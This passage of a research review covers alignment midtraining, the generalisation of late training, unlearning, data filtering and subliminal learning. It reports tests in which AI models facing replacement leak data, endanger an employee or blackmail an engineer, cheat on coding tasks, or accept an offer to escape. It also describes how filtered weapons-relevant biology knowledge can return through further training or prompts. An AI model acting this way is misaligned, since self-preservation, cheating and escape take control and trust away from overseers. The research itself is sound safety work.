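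Two per cent of the later examples outweighed 190 million tokens of midtraining, which is a problem for any claim that early or midtraining documents determine how a model will behave. Other results are mixed. Baines and colleagues cite work which found that documents explaining a developer's specification for its model can shape what later fine-tuning teaches. They also cite tests at OpenAI in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear after training for reasoning.

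### Could synthetic documents backfire?

A more speculative objection is that a capable model may notice that these documents are fake. No other text in its training data refers to the events they describe, and language models are good at recognising machine-written text. The model might conclude that its developers distrusted it and tried to manipulate its picture of the world. Many fictional characters rebel when they discover such a deception, and the model could come to resemble them. If early training does make behaviour more durable, that could include this rebelliousness.

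There is currently no experimental evidence for this objection. One reply is that a model has little awareness of its own situation during pretraining, and by the time it can reason about its training, the documents have already shaped it. Another is that developers use machine-written text for many other purposes, so a model would have no particular reason to resent these documents. Defenders of the objection answer that synthetic mathematics problems teach a skill, whereas stories about AI systems contain claims about the world, and a model may care more about whether those are true.

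Slocum and colleagues' experiments on false facts offer some support to each side. Models absorbed a document's contents about as well when its source was labelled unreliable, which suggests that they don't discount suspect documents much. But they absorbed false facts less firmly when those facts contradicted basic knowledge, and a more capable model might see invented stories about AI as contradicting basic knowledge too. The experiments also used far less text than Tice and colleagues' early runs.

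Developers could avoid the deception by stating in each document that it is synthetic and what it is for. They could also use documents that set out principles without inventing events, or real writing about cooperative AI, although there may not be enough of it. If labels matter as little as Slocum and colleagues found, openly synthetic documents should work nearly as well, and testing this in a run of a billion tokens would take little compute.

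## How far does behaviour trained in late generalise, and does it last?

The documents that Tice and colleagues added late in training changed a model's answers to two-option questions about situations much like those in the documents. A developer who adds such documents to an existing model usually also wants the behaviour to carry over to tasks that the training never covered, and to survive later training. Several groups tested this during 2026. Some found large gains and others almost none, in experiments that differed in many ways at once.

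### The same examples, different values

Examples of good behaviour are usually consistent with more than one underlying value. If a developer fine-tunes a model on chats in which the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie, the model might learn to favour affordable things, American things, or just cream cheese.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to control how a model would generalise before fine-tuning it. They wrote two model specs, documents that set out how a model should behave and why. One explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. They trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on synthetic documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats. The copy trained on the affordability spec then preferred cheaper art, transport and clothes, while the copy trained on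 the America spec took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

They then tried the method on a more serious test, called agentic misalignment. A model runs a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. The spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning chats were single exchanges with a user, with no tools and no email. These are the rates of harmful action, in per cent:

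| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor chats | 68 | 54 |
| Chats with written-out reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents about the spec, then the chats | 5 | 7 |

Li and colleagues say that neither documents nor chats alone came close to the combination. That is fair for Qwen2.5 but overstated for Qwen3, where the chats alone produced most of the combination's effect.

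The advantage also depends on how many chats the developer uses. With 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many chats to reach the same rate, and Qwen3 about a tenth. But when Li and colleagues raised the number of chats to 80,000, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents. The rate was then near zero for both versions, so a harder test might still have shown a difference. A laboratory with a very large post-training budget may gain little from the documents.

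Some models trained on a spec of bare rules reinterpreted those rules to justify harmful actions. Li and colleagues found that explaining the values behind the rules reduced this more than adding detailed sub-rules did. Qwen2.5 did it 20 per cent of the time with bare rules, 12 per cent with sub-rules added, and 2 per cent with explanations instead of sub-rules.

### Repeating the experiment on other models

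In September 2026, Baines and colleagues repeated both experiments. The main result on the email test held up well. Li and colleagues' released models took harmful actions 3 and 11 per cent of the time, and models that Baines and colleagues trained did so 6 and 11 per cent of the time.

The cheese result was much less reliable. Documents about American values could make a model more pro-American whatever it learns later, or they could change what it learns from the cheese chats. Only the second effect supports the claim that midtraining controls how a model generalises. To isolate it, Baines and colleagues calculated

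T(documents, chats) − T(no documents, chats) − T(documents, no chats) + T(neither)

where T is how strongly the model shows the value. If the documents alone add 10 points, the chats alone add 5 and both together add 15, the result is zero. A positive result means the two do more together than separately.

They tested six models with two values each. The joint effect was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. Llama showed it for America but not for affordability, and Mistral's Nemo showed the reverse. Each case had one training run, so some of this variation is probably noise, but a developer couldn't count on the effect for any particular model and value.

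Baines and colleagues also tested generalisation in their own experiment with AI clerks who assign trading crews. The clerks' charter had seven clauses that could decide an assignment. The midtraining documents covered all seven, but the fine-tuning examples needed only five. On the other two, midtraining raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter from 19 to 53 per cent, and that of a Gemma model with 27 billion weights from 26 to 37 per cent. So the models learned some of the behaviour from the documents, but not reliably. The gain shrank when the documents gave general descriptions of those two clauses instead of worked examples. This matters because developers mostly want midtraining for behaviour they can't demonstrate.

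In another experiment, they invented a version of Python with unusual rules and fine-tuned models on examples of only some of those rules. The models then followed the remaining rules less often than before fine-tuning.

### Documents and stories about Claude

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the models' training for good behaviour had been ordinary chat, without tools. Their explanation is that in an unfamiliar setting, Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in such stories. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

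They therefore tried to change how the model predicted AIs would behave. They trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have) and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then gave them ordinary chat training. The best mixture lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail or anything like it. Many of them showed ordinary difficult conversations and narrated the character's thoughts, such as how it kept calm or set a boundary.

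Kutasov and colleagues also compared training on documents with training on chats. They made each chat by writing a question that a user might ask and using a document, lightly reworded, as the answer. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it. On open-ended questions about values, models trained on the two formats did almost equally well.

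The researchers suspect that a model learns facts mainly from documents and learns how to use them from chats. A chat full of unfamiliar facts may teach it that assistants make things up, much as Gekhman and colleagues found with new facts in question-and-answer form. Chats may also implant facts less well because chat training usually leaves the user's words out of the loss. When Slocum and colleagues included those words, conversations implanted facts as effectively as documents did.

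For behaviour, a small set of well-chosen chats did better still. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios closely resembling the tests, in which the assistant did nothing wrong. This lowered the average rate of harmful action only from 22 to 15 per cent. Using answers in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3 per cent, and using more of these answers lowered it to about 1 per cent. They matched that result with a set one twenty-eighth the size, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. These advice chats looked much less like the tests, yet the model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour.

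To test whether the improvement lasts, Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a smaller Claude model. The versions trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage throughout. However, the tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the advantage would last through long training on code or mathematics, where nothing in the reward favours good behaviour. Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but it also made many other changes to those models' training.

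### Gemini 3 Flash

Google DeepMind tried a similar method on Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote a list of desirable traits, generated blog posts, emails and research papers describing a Gemini with those traits, then fine-tuned the model on chats that showed the traits. All the chats were single exchanges in which a user asked for difficult advice. The tests were quite different from these chats. In one, another model played a therapy client with escalating delusions. In another, an auditor spent five turns trying to make the model violate a particular trait, changing tactics along the way.

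Chat fine-tuning improved the results on every alignment test. Midtraining improved most of them, and its gains often added to those from chat fine-tuning. But the team spent many weeks getting no benefit from midtraining, and often damaged the model's general abilities. They suspect that starting from a pretrained checkpoint helped, rather than from one that had already learned to chat, though they didn't test this separately.

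Early midtrained models could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Models could also pick up unintended habits from the data. In one set of chats, the assistant asked for clarification whenever a question was vague. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

The team also noticed that because their synthetic chats contained no tool use, a model trained on them could forget how to use tools. In testing, an agent that can't use its tools may look as if it is refusing to do harm. Mixing in ordinary chat data helped prevent this.

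### Little effect after reasoning training

The clearest negative result comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained the first on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' positive documents (about 340 million tokens), trained the second on the same number of negative ones, and gave the third no extra documents. All three then went through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the documents' effect.

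On Tice and colleagues' two-option questions, the version trained on positive documents did best and the version trained on negative ones did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues found, and smaller still on the textbook questions, which are less like the documents.

On more realistic tests, the order mostly disappeared. The researchers ran seven chat tests, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations that tend to produce deceptive answers. The versions trained on positive and negative documents scored about the same on five. On a sixth, which tested concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the negative version did better. Both did at least as well on all seven as the version trained on neither set, so training on documents about AI misbehaviour may help a model recognise it, whether the documents are positive or negative. On tests of agents, such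 as impossible coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the three versions' average scores were statistically indistinguishable.

The positive documents did help on the seventh chat test, which was blackmail. This considerably narrows the disagreement with Anthropic, because blackmail is the result Kutasov and colleagues emphasise.

### Compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose a value that ordinary post-training neither teaches nor opposes. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a finished assistant, on about 2,500 documents that presented concern for animals as part of competent work. They trained another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Both copies then had ordinary instruction tuning with nothing about animals in it. A language model graded their answers to 26 questions about situations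 affecting animals. The scores are in per cent:

| Unrelated examples since | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

The documents' 36-point lead had disappeared after 5,000 examples. Forgetting can't fully explain this, because the second copy gained 11 points from training that never mentioned animals. The test seems to reward thorough answers as well as compassion. The documents also supplied about 27 times as many tokens, so their early lead may be due more to quantity than to format.

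The table also does not show that the value disappeared, since both copies had learned about animals. In a separate comparison, a model trained on the animal documents scored 55.7, and one trained on documents about urban density scored 44.8. The animal documents also made the model more compassionate towards people, although they never mentioned people, and that effect survived further instruction tuning.

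A follow-up suggests the subject of later training matters. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 documents about animals and then on 5,000 examples of either general helpfulness or coding. The score on English questions was 60.2 before the later training, 35.7 after the helpfulness examples and 65.2 after the coding ones. Reinforcement learning produced scores in the same order.

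Seawell and colleagues conclude that training on coding preserves the value because the two have little in common, while helpfulness training competes with it. A simpler possibility is that the helpfulness examples just taught the model to answer hard questions badly. The gap between the two models was nearly as large on English questions about moral uncertainty in general, at 46.4 against 71.9. A control group without the animal documents, given the same two kinds of later training, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

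### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that late changes are fragile because of *elasticity*, a general tendency of models to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

According to this argument, training a model to predict text is the same as training it to compress text, because a program can use the model's predictions to store text in fewer bits. A network of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so it uses most of its capacity for the patterns that save the most bits overall, which come from the largest dataset.

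Now suppose the model has compressed a huge pretraining set D₁ and a small alignment set D₂ together, and a developer adds a little new data. Under certain assumptions, Ji and colleagues prove that the fit to each set worsens in inverse proportion to its size:

|D₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| · Δ₂

Here Δ is how much worse the model fits that set, and the relation holds up to a constant factor. They compare the relation to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiff one hardly moves. The seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on about 130 times as many tokens in pretraining as in instruction tuning, so its fit to the instruction data should worsen roughly 130 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

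The proof's weak point is that it treats all the data together, as if order made no difference. Real training happens in sequence, and the most recent data has far more influence than its share of the tokens would suggest. In *DeepSeekMath*, for example, a model trained on code and then on mathematics lost much of its ability to program. The proof also assumes that the datasets are independent and follow a particular statistical distribution. Ji and colleagues name the distribution assumption as their main theoretical limitation.

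They did two kinds of experiment. In the first, they fine-tuned a base model, saved checkpoints along the way and collected answers from each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers (forward) and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers (backward). Training backward gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one case the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. They take this to mean that models resist alignment. But the two directions train on different answers, and the loss would also be lower going backward if earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable text.

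In the second, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, either safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 bad ones. Models trained on more good examples scored higher at first, but fell faster and ended up lower. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. These results fit elasticity, but they also fit Springer and colleagues' finding that longer pretraining makes a model fragile, since a fragile model would change easily under further training without tending to return to any earlier behaviour.

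A later theory favours a more general kind of rebound. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, calculated how one step of fine-tuning changes q, the probability that a model's answer is aligned. One part of the change comes from the new data. The other comes from the model's current predictions, and in the simplest case it is proportional to

(1 − q) · b − q · a

where a and b measure how concentrated the model's predictions are when it is heading for an aligned or a misaligned answer. If a and b are equal, this is −0.8a when q is 0.9 and +0.8a when q is 0.1. So a badly behaved model should tend to rebound towards good behaviour, just as a well-behaved one tends to rebound away from it. The experiments by Huang and colleagues on safety, sentiment and deliberately misaligned models agree with this. Rebound therefore needn't be a return to pretraining. It also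 seems to be stronger after training on less varied data, which is a practical reason to vary the examples.

### When narrow training spreads

Training on a few thousand examples about one subject can alter how a model behaves outside that subject, so the changes made by late training are not always shallow. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and found that the models began to behave badly in unrelated situations. They called this emergent misalignment.

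In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) produced the effect in a model with 120 billion weights by fine-tuning it on about 18,000 chats that gave dangerous financial, medical and sporting advice. The model then misbehaved in 41 per cent of cases across six tests on other subjects, including questions about its goals and an offer to help it escape. One of the tests measures whether a model answers forbidden requests. A model with little safety training may do this anyway, so the bad advice may not account for all of the 41 per cent.

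They also used midtraining to limit the spread. Before the fine-tuning, they trained another copy on 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that misbehave only in a special research setting, identified by a made-up word. They then put that word in the instructions of the bad advice chats. When tested without the word, this copy misbehaved in 17 per cent of cases. Using the word in the instructions without training on the documents first didn't help, so the documents must have given the word its meaning.

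This is good evidence that midtraining can change what a model learns later, but midtraining is not yet a dependable way to do so. The results didn't hold up reliably in models of 30 and 550 billion weights from the same family, and instructions resembling those used in training brought some of the bad behaviour back. An instruction during fine-tuning that openly told the model to give harmful advice limited the spread of bad behaviour about as well, without midtraining.

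Emergent misalignment counts against the view that late training is always shallow. A supporter of elasticity could reply that pretraining data contains plenty of bad behaviour, so the fine-tuning may bring back something that was already there. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) give this some support in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, where they found that the misbehaviour is broad but uneven, and that a model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning partly predict its scores on particular questions afterwards. Good behaviour can also spread from a narrow training set, as it did from Anthropic's advice chats. How far a late change spreads may depend less on its size than on whether the model already has a general pattern for it to strengthen.

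### Why the results differ

| Study | Model | Late data | Training after that | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, 32 billion weights | Documents about a model spec | Chats showing the behaviour | Email agent facing replacement | Harmful actions fell from 68 to 5% and from 54 to 7% |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude models | Constitution documents and stories | Ordinary chats; in another test, reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Blackmail and similar traps | Blackmail fell from 65 to 19%; gains lasted |
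| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Flash | Documents about traits | Chats showing the traits, mixed with ordinary ones | Long conversations and agent tasks | Better on most tests |
| OpenAI | About the size of o4-mini | Scenarios from Tice and colleagues | Reasoning training, no safety training | Two-option questions, chats, agent tasks | Clear effect only near the documents |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Documents about animals | 5,000 general instructions | Written answers | Lead over question-and-answer training gone |
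| Seawell and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Documents about animals | 5,000 helpfulness or coding examples | Written answers | Score went from 60 to 36% after helpfulness examples and from 60 to 65% after coding ones |
| Baines and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | Documents about a charter | Examples of five clauses out of seven | The other two clauses | Compliance rose from 19 to 53% |

The amount of data used late in training is not the main reason for the disagreement, since OpenAI used about eight times as many tokens as Li and colleagues did in their tests of fine-tuning budgets and found a much smaller effect.

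Differences between the tests explain more. Li and colleagues wrote their spec about self-preservation and tested for it in a new setting. OpenAI tested for many behaviours that its documents barely covered, such as cheating on coding tasks. Both laboratories tested for blackmail, and positive documents helped in both cases.

Later training that encourages the same behaviour as the documents probably also helps. Li and colleagues and Google DeepMind both followed their documents with chats that showed the behaviour, while OpenAI's model had no such examples. Such chats can't be essential, because Kutasov and colleagues lowered the blackmail rate with only ordinary chats after the documents.

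The kind of later training may matter just as much. Baines and colleagues compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on crew assignments where the charter and the lowest price agreed, so neither method favoured one over the other. After fine-tuning, a midtrained Gemma model followed the charter 34 per cent more often than a control. After reinforcement learning without written-out reasoning, the difference was 8 per cent, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the midtrained model wrote out its reasoning, it often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the options, sometimes in the charter's exact words, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. This looks like OpenAI's result on a small scale. But Seawell and colleagues' coding examples did not reduce compassion, so training on technical skills doesn't always remove a value. Five thousand examples are also far fewer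 than a full round of reasoning training would use.

The content of the documents is another possible explanation. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's documents described the model by name, while Tice and colleagues' described AIs in general. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that documents worked better when they linked compassion to AI assistants than when they discussed only animals, so documents may need to connect their content to the model in some way to affect its behaviour.

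Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their result differs from Tice and colleagues' because they started from a finished assistant instead of a base model. Seawell and colleagues describe their starting model as a base model, yet helpfulness training still cut its score sharply. If that description is accurate, their result weakens Brazilek and Tidmarsh's explanation.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time in a large model. A useful first experiment would apply OpenAI's reasoning training to models trained on Li and colleagues' documents, with and without the matching chats, and then run OpenAI's tests on them.

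## Can later training remove what earlier training put in?

A model's answers show whether training has added a fact, but they are a less reliable test of whether training has removed one. A model that stops giving an answer may have lost the knowledge, or it may have learned not to output it. With current methods, the knowledge usually remains, and a little further training brings it back. Models that never had the knowledge can need much more training to acquire it, which is one of the better arguments for starting from random weights.

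### Hidden or gone

Researchers call this kind of training unlearning. The simplest method trains the model to predict unwanted text badly while it keeps predicting other text well, by minimising

J_keep − J_remove

where both terms are next-token losses. Other methods push the model towards giving every token the same probability on unwanted text, or push its activations in a random direction. A small change that stops the knowledge from reaching the output can satisfy any of these goals, so training has no particular reason to erase the knowledge itself. In one experiment, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearning had mostly suppressed the usual wording of an answer and left the fact largely intact.

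*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes such suppression from true forgetting, in which the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the unwanted data. It calls true forgetting an open challenge.

Training a model to behave like one that never saw certain data may not remove everything it learned from that data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's token probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they later trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

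They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only one. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. So two models can give nearly the same outputs while one still holds a language in its weights. A better test of removal is how much further training the model needs to regain the ability, compared with a model that never had it.

### Leaving the text out

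O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, applied this test to models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They removed training text on biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. They tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about related but less dangerous biology.

The filter first checks each document against a list of about 6,000 terms and keeps any with fewer than two of them. A small classifier then selects which of the remaining documents to remove. A stronger version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of the midtraining documents. A weaker version uses the classifier in midtraining only, where it removed 4.96 per cent. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the training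 compute.

The filtered models scored near chance when they judged each answer without seeing the other options. They did somewhat better when they saw all four, possibly because they had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Their general abilities hardly changed, although EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the work, mentions a slight drop on MMLU with the stronger filter.

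O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when it starts to process an unwanted subject. Before any further training, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. But a small amount of training on biology papers undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles also undid circuit breaking, but it didn't improve the filtered models' test scores. Those articles could hardly have taught the biology, so the circuit-broken model must have had the knowledge all along.

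Three hundred million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the original training. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run a hundred steps of training can probably run thousands. They think good training text would be harder to get, and note that WMDP's data and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. EleutherAI describes the models as resistant rather than robust, and doesn't expect them to withstand unlimited training on good data.

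### Anthropic's 33 per cent

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, found a smaller effect at Anthropic. They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, trained a model from scratch, and reported a 33 per cent relative reduction in its score on questions about such weapons. The model's accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25, so the reduction is

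(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Measuring from chance is reasonable, since a model with no relevant knowledge still scores 25. But the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance, so there was little knowledge for filtering to remove. Each score also has an error of 0.4 points, so the reduction could be from about 28 to 39 per cent. Scores on general benchmarks did not drop significantly.

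A filter that works well on test documents can fail on real data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of six classifiers at spotting harmful documents written for the test. But when Chen and colleagues used it to check what a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting filter slightly *raised* the model's score on the weapons questions. They suspect that real pretraining documents were too different from the test documents. They didn't test how well the model trained on filtered data withstood further training.

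### Finer filters and active suppression

A mostly harmless document can contain a few harmful sentences, so Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens instead of whole documents in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The document-filtered model did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models.

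They also measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model. A model whose training data had been filtered by token needed 13 times as much as one that had gone through unlearning. A model whose data had been filtered by document needed only 1.5 times as much, a much smaller advantage over unlearning than O'Brien and colleagues found.

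*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used the same measure and found that, in a model with a billion weights, the effect of document filtering disappeared after only 100,000 tokens of further training. That is 1/3,000 of the training that the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood. The difference in measure probably explains much of the gap, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, but it needs particular facts to answer exam questions. The experiments also used different models, subjects and data, so there is no single figure for how long the effect of filtering lasts.

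Glarou and Jaggi then made the ignorance harder to undo by using some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step that raised its loss on those documents:

θ ← θ + c · η · ∇J_remove(θ)

Here c sets the strength of the step, which the optimiser adjusts as usual. The billion-weight model now needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, while a model of 113 million weights needed 3 times as many. The method damaged answers about biology more than filtering alone did, but hardly affected the loss on general text.

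Suppression can start partway through pretraining. When Glarou and Jaggi started it 60 per cent of the way through, the knowledge was even harder to acquire afterwards than when they started at the beginning. In a model of 521 million weights, though, the late start did more damage to general and biological knowledge, and starting at the beginning gave about 85 per cent as much resistance. All these models had trained on filtered data from the start, so the experiment doesn't show that late suppression would work on a model that had already trained on the medical documents.

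Developers can also train the model on the unwanted text but confine what it learns from that text to designated weights, which they can later remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested this by removing biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. The method gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than either a narrow or a broad filter. It also works better than filtering when the classifier misses some unwanted documents, because training on those documents still mostly changes the designated weights.

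### What filtering doesn't prevent

A model can still use information it didn't learn in training if that information is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right one. This matters for any model that can search the web, because it could look up what it didn't learn.

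Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented it from using the abstracts, but none of the defences held against further training combined with information in the prompt. EleutherAI points out that a company running its own model could take advantage of this weakness by leaving sensitive knowledge out of the weights and giving only trusted users access to a database of it.

Filtering can also remove understanding that a model needs. Rathi and Radford tested whether models trained on filtered data could still learn to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. Models trained on data filtered by token learned this well and refused medical questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data. The model trained on data filtered by document refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

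Rathi and Radford think the successful models were mainly telling familiar words from unfamiliar ones. As evidence, they found that filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach a filtered model to avoid medicine altogether, but would have trouble teaching it to answer questions about one branch and refuse those about another.

Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can keep out precise scientific facts because they come from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no specialised knowledge to be rude or go along with a harmful request. They tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered for harmful content and found that these weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour. This fits the earlier finding that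 removing text about AI improved a model's choices much less than adding good examples did.

### Distillation into damaged weights

Filtering requires a developer to classify the whole pretraining corpus and train again. Lee and colleagues offer a way to reuse the existing model, based on distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). It has three steps:

1. **Suppress.** The developer applies ordinary unlearning to the model, using a small set of labelled examples. The result is the teacher.
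2. **Damage.** The developer copies the teacher's weights, shrinks them all and adds random noise. The damaged copy is the student.
3. **Repair.** The student trains on unlabelled text to match the teacher's token probabilities, until it recovers at least 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on what the developer wants to keep.

The damage affects wanted and unwanted abilities alike. The teacher no longer shows the unwanted ones, so the repair mostly restores the others. The student's starting weights are

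θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

where N is a fresh set of random weights and β sets the scale of the noise. If α is 0, the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher. If α and β are both 1, it starts from random initialisation. Trained and random weights are therefore two ends of a scale, and a developer can choose any point between them.

In most of their experiments β was 0.1, so the method mainly shrank the old weights. At an α of 0.6, for instance, each weight keeps 40 per cent of its value and gets a little noise. Ash and Adams did much the same to help their image models learn new data, but here it makes the model lose old abilities.

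Lee and colleagues measured robustness by how well the model performed the unwanted task after further training on it:

R = (P_student − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

P_unlearned is the performance of a model that was only unlearned, and P_filtered is the performance of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. R is 0 if the student is no more robust than the unlearned model and 1 if it is as robust as the model trained on filtered data. When the unwanted ability was Korean, R rose roughly in proportion to the training needed for the repair, and even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably. When it was multiplication and division, α made a meaningful difference only at 0.55 or above.

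At the strongest setting, the method was as robust as perfect filtering and used 60 to 80 per cent of the compute needed for retraining. The compute saving may be smaller, because Lee and colleagues counted only training steps. In distillation the teacher also has to process each token, which by the usual estimate adds about a third to the compute for each step. That would raise the total to between 80 and 107 per cent of retraining. The saving in labels is much more impressive, since only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data needed them.

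The method was less convincing on a real pretrained model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights. It slowed the return of hazardous knowledge, but the MMLU score fell by about 4.9 per cent, and some other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair, which used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original pretraining. Testing that explanation would require a much longer repair.

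### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation into random weights leaves out abilities the teacher doesn't show, but it can pass on unintended traits. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference, such as a love of owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the preference and trained a student on the rest, and the student came to prefer owls too. They called this subliminal learning and found that it happened mainly when both models had started from the same weights.

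They explained it with an argument whose simplest form is short. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's, where Δ is the small change that produced the preference. For a given text, let J be the matrix of slopes that gives how each output changes with each weight. The two models' outputs differ by about JΔ. If the student reduces the squared difference by gradient descent, its first step is η · JᵀJΔ, and the overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

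Δᵀ · (η · JᵀJΔ) = η · |JΔ|²

This is never negative, whatever the text is about. Learning to imitate the teacher on numbers can therefore move the student towards the teacher's other traits. A student with different starting weights has different slopes, so the guarantee no longer holds.

But transfer can still happen without the guarantee. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, an EleutherAI project, tested many pairs of small models. Some of the published Pythia models that were supposed to have different starting weights turned out to have the same ones, so the researchers trained new models for the comparison. They counted how often a student came to favour the teacher's animal more than every control student, trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The last column gives the typical increase in the animal's probability in those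 runs, in percentage points:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
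| OLMo, different starting weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row is well above chance. Sharing starting weights helped a good deal in Pythia but made no clear difference in OLMo once the training text also differed.

Part of the signal was how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that appeared about as often as in the teacher's answers. This kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo.

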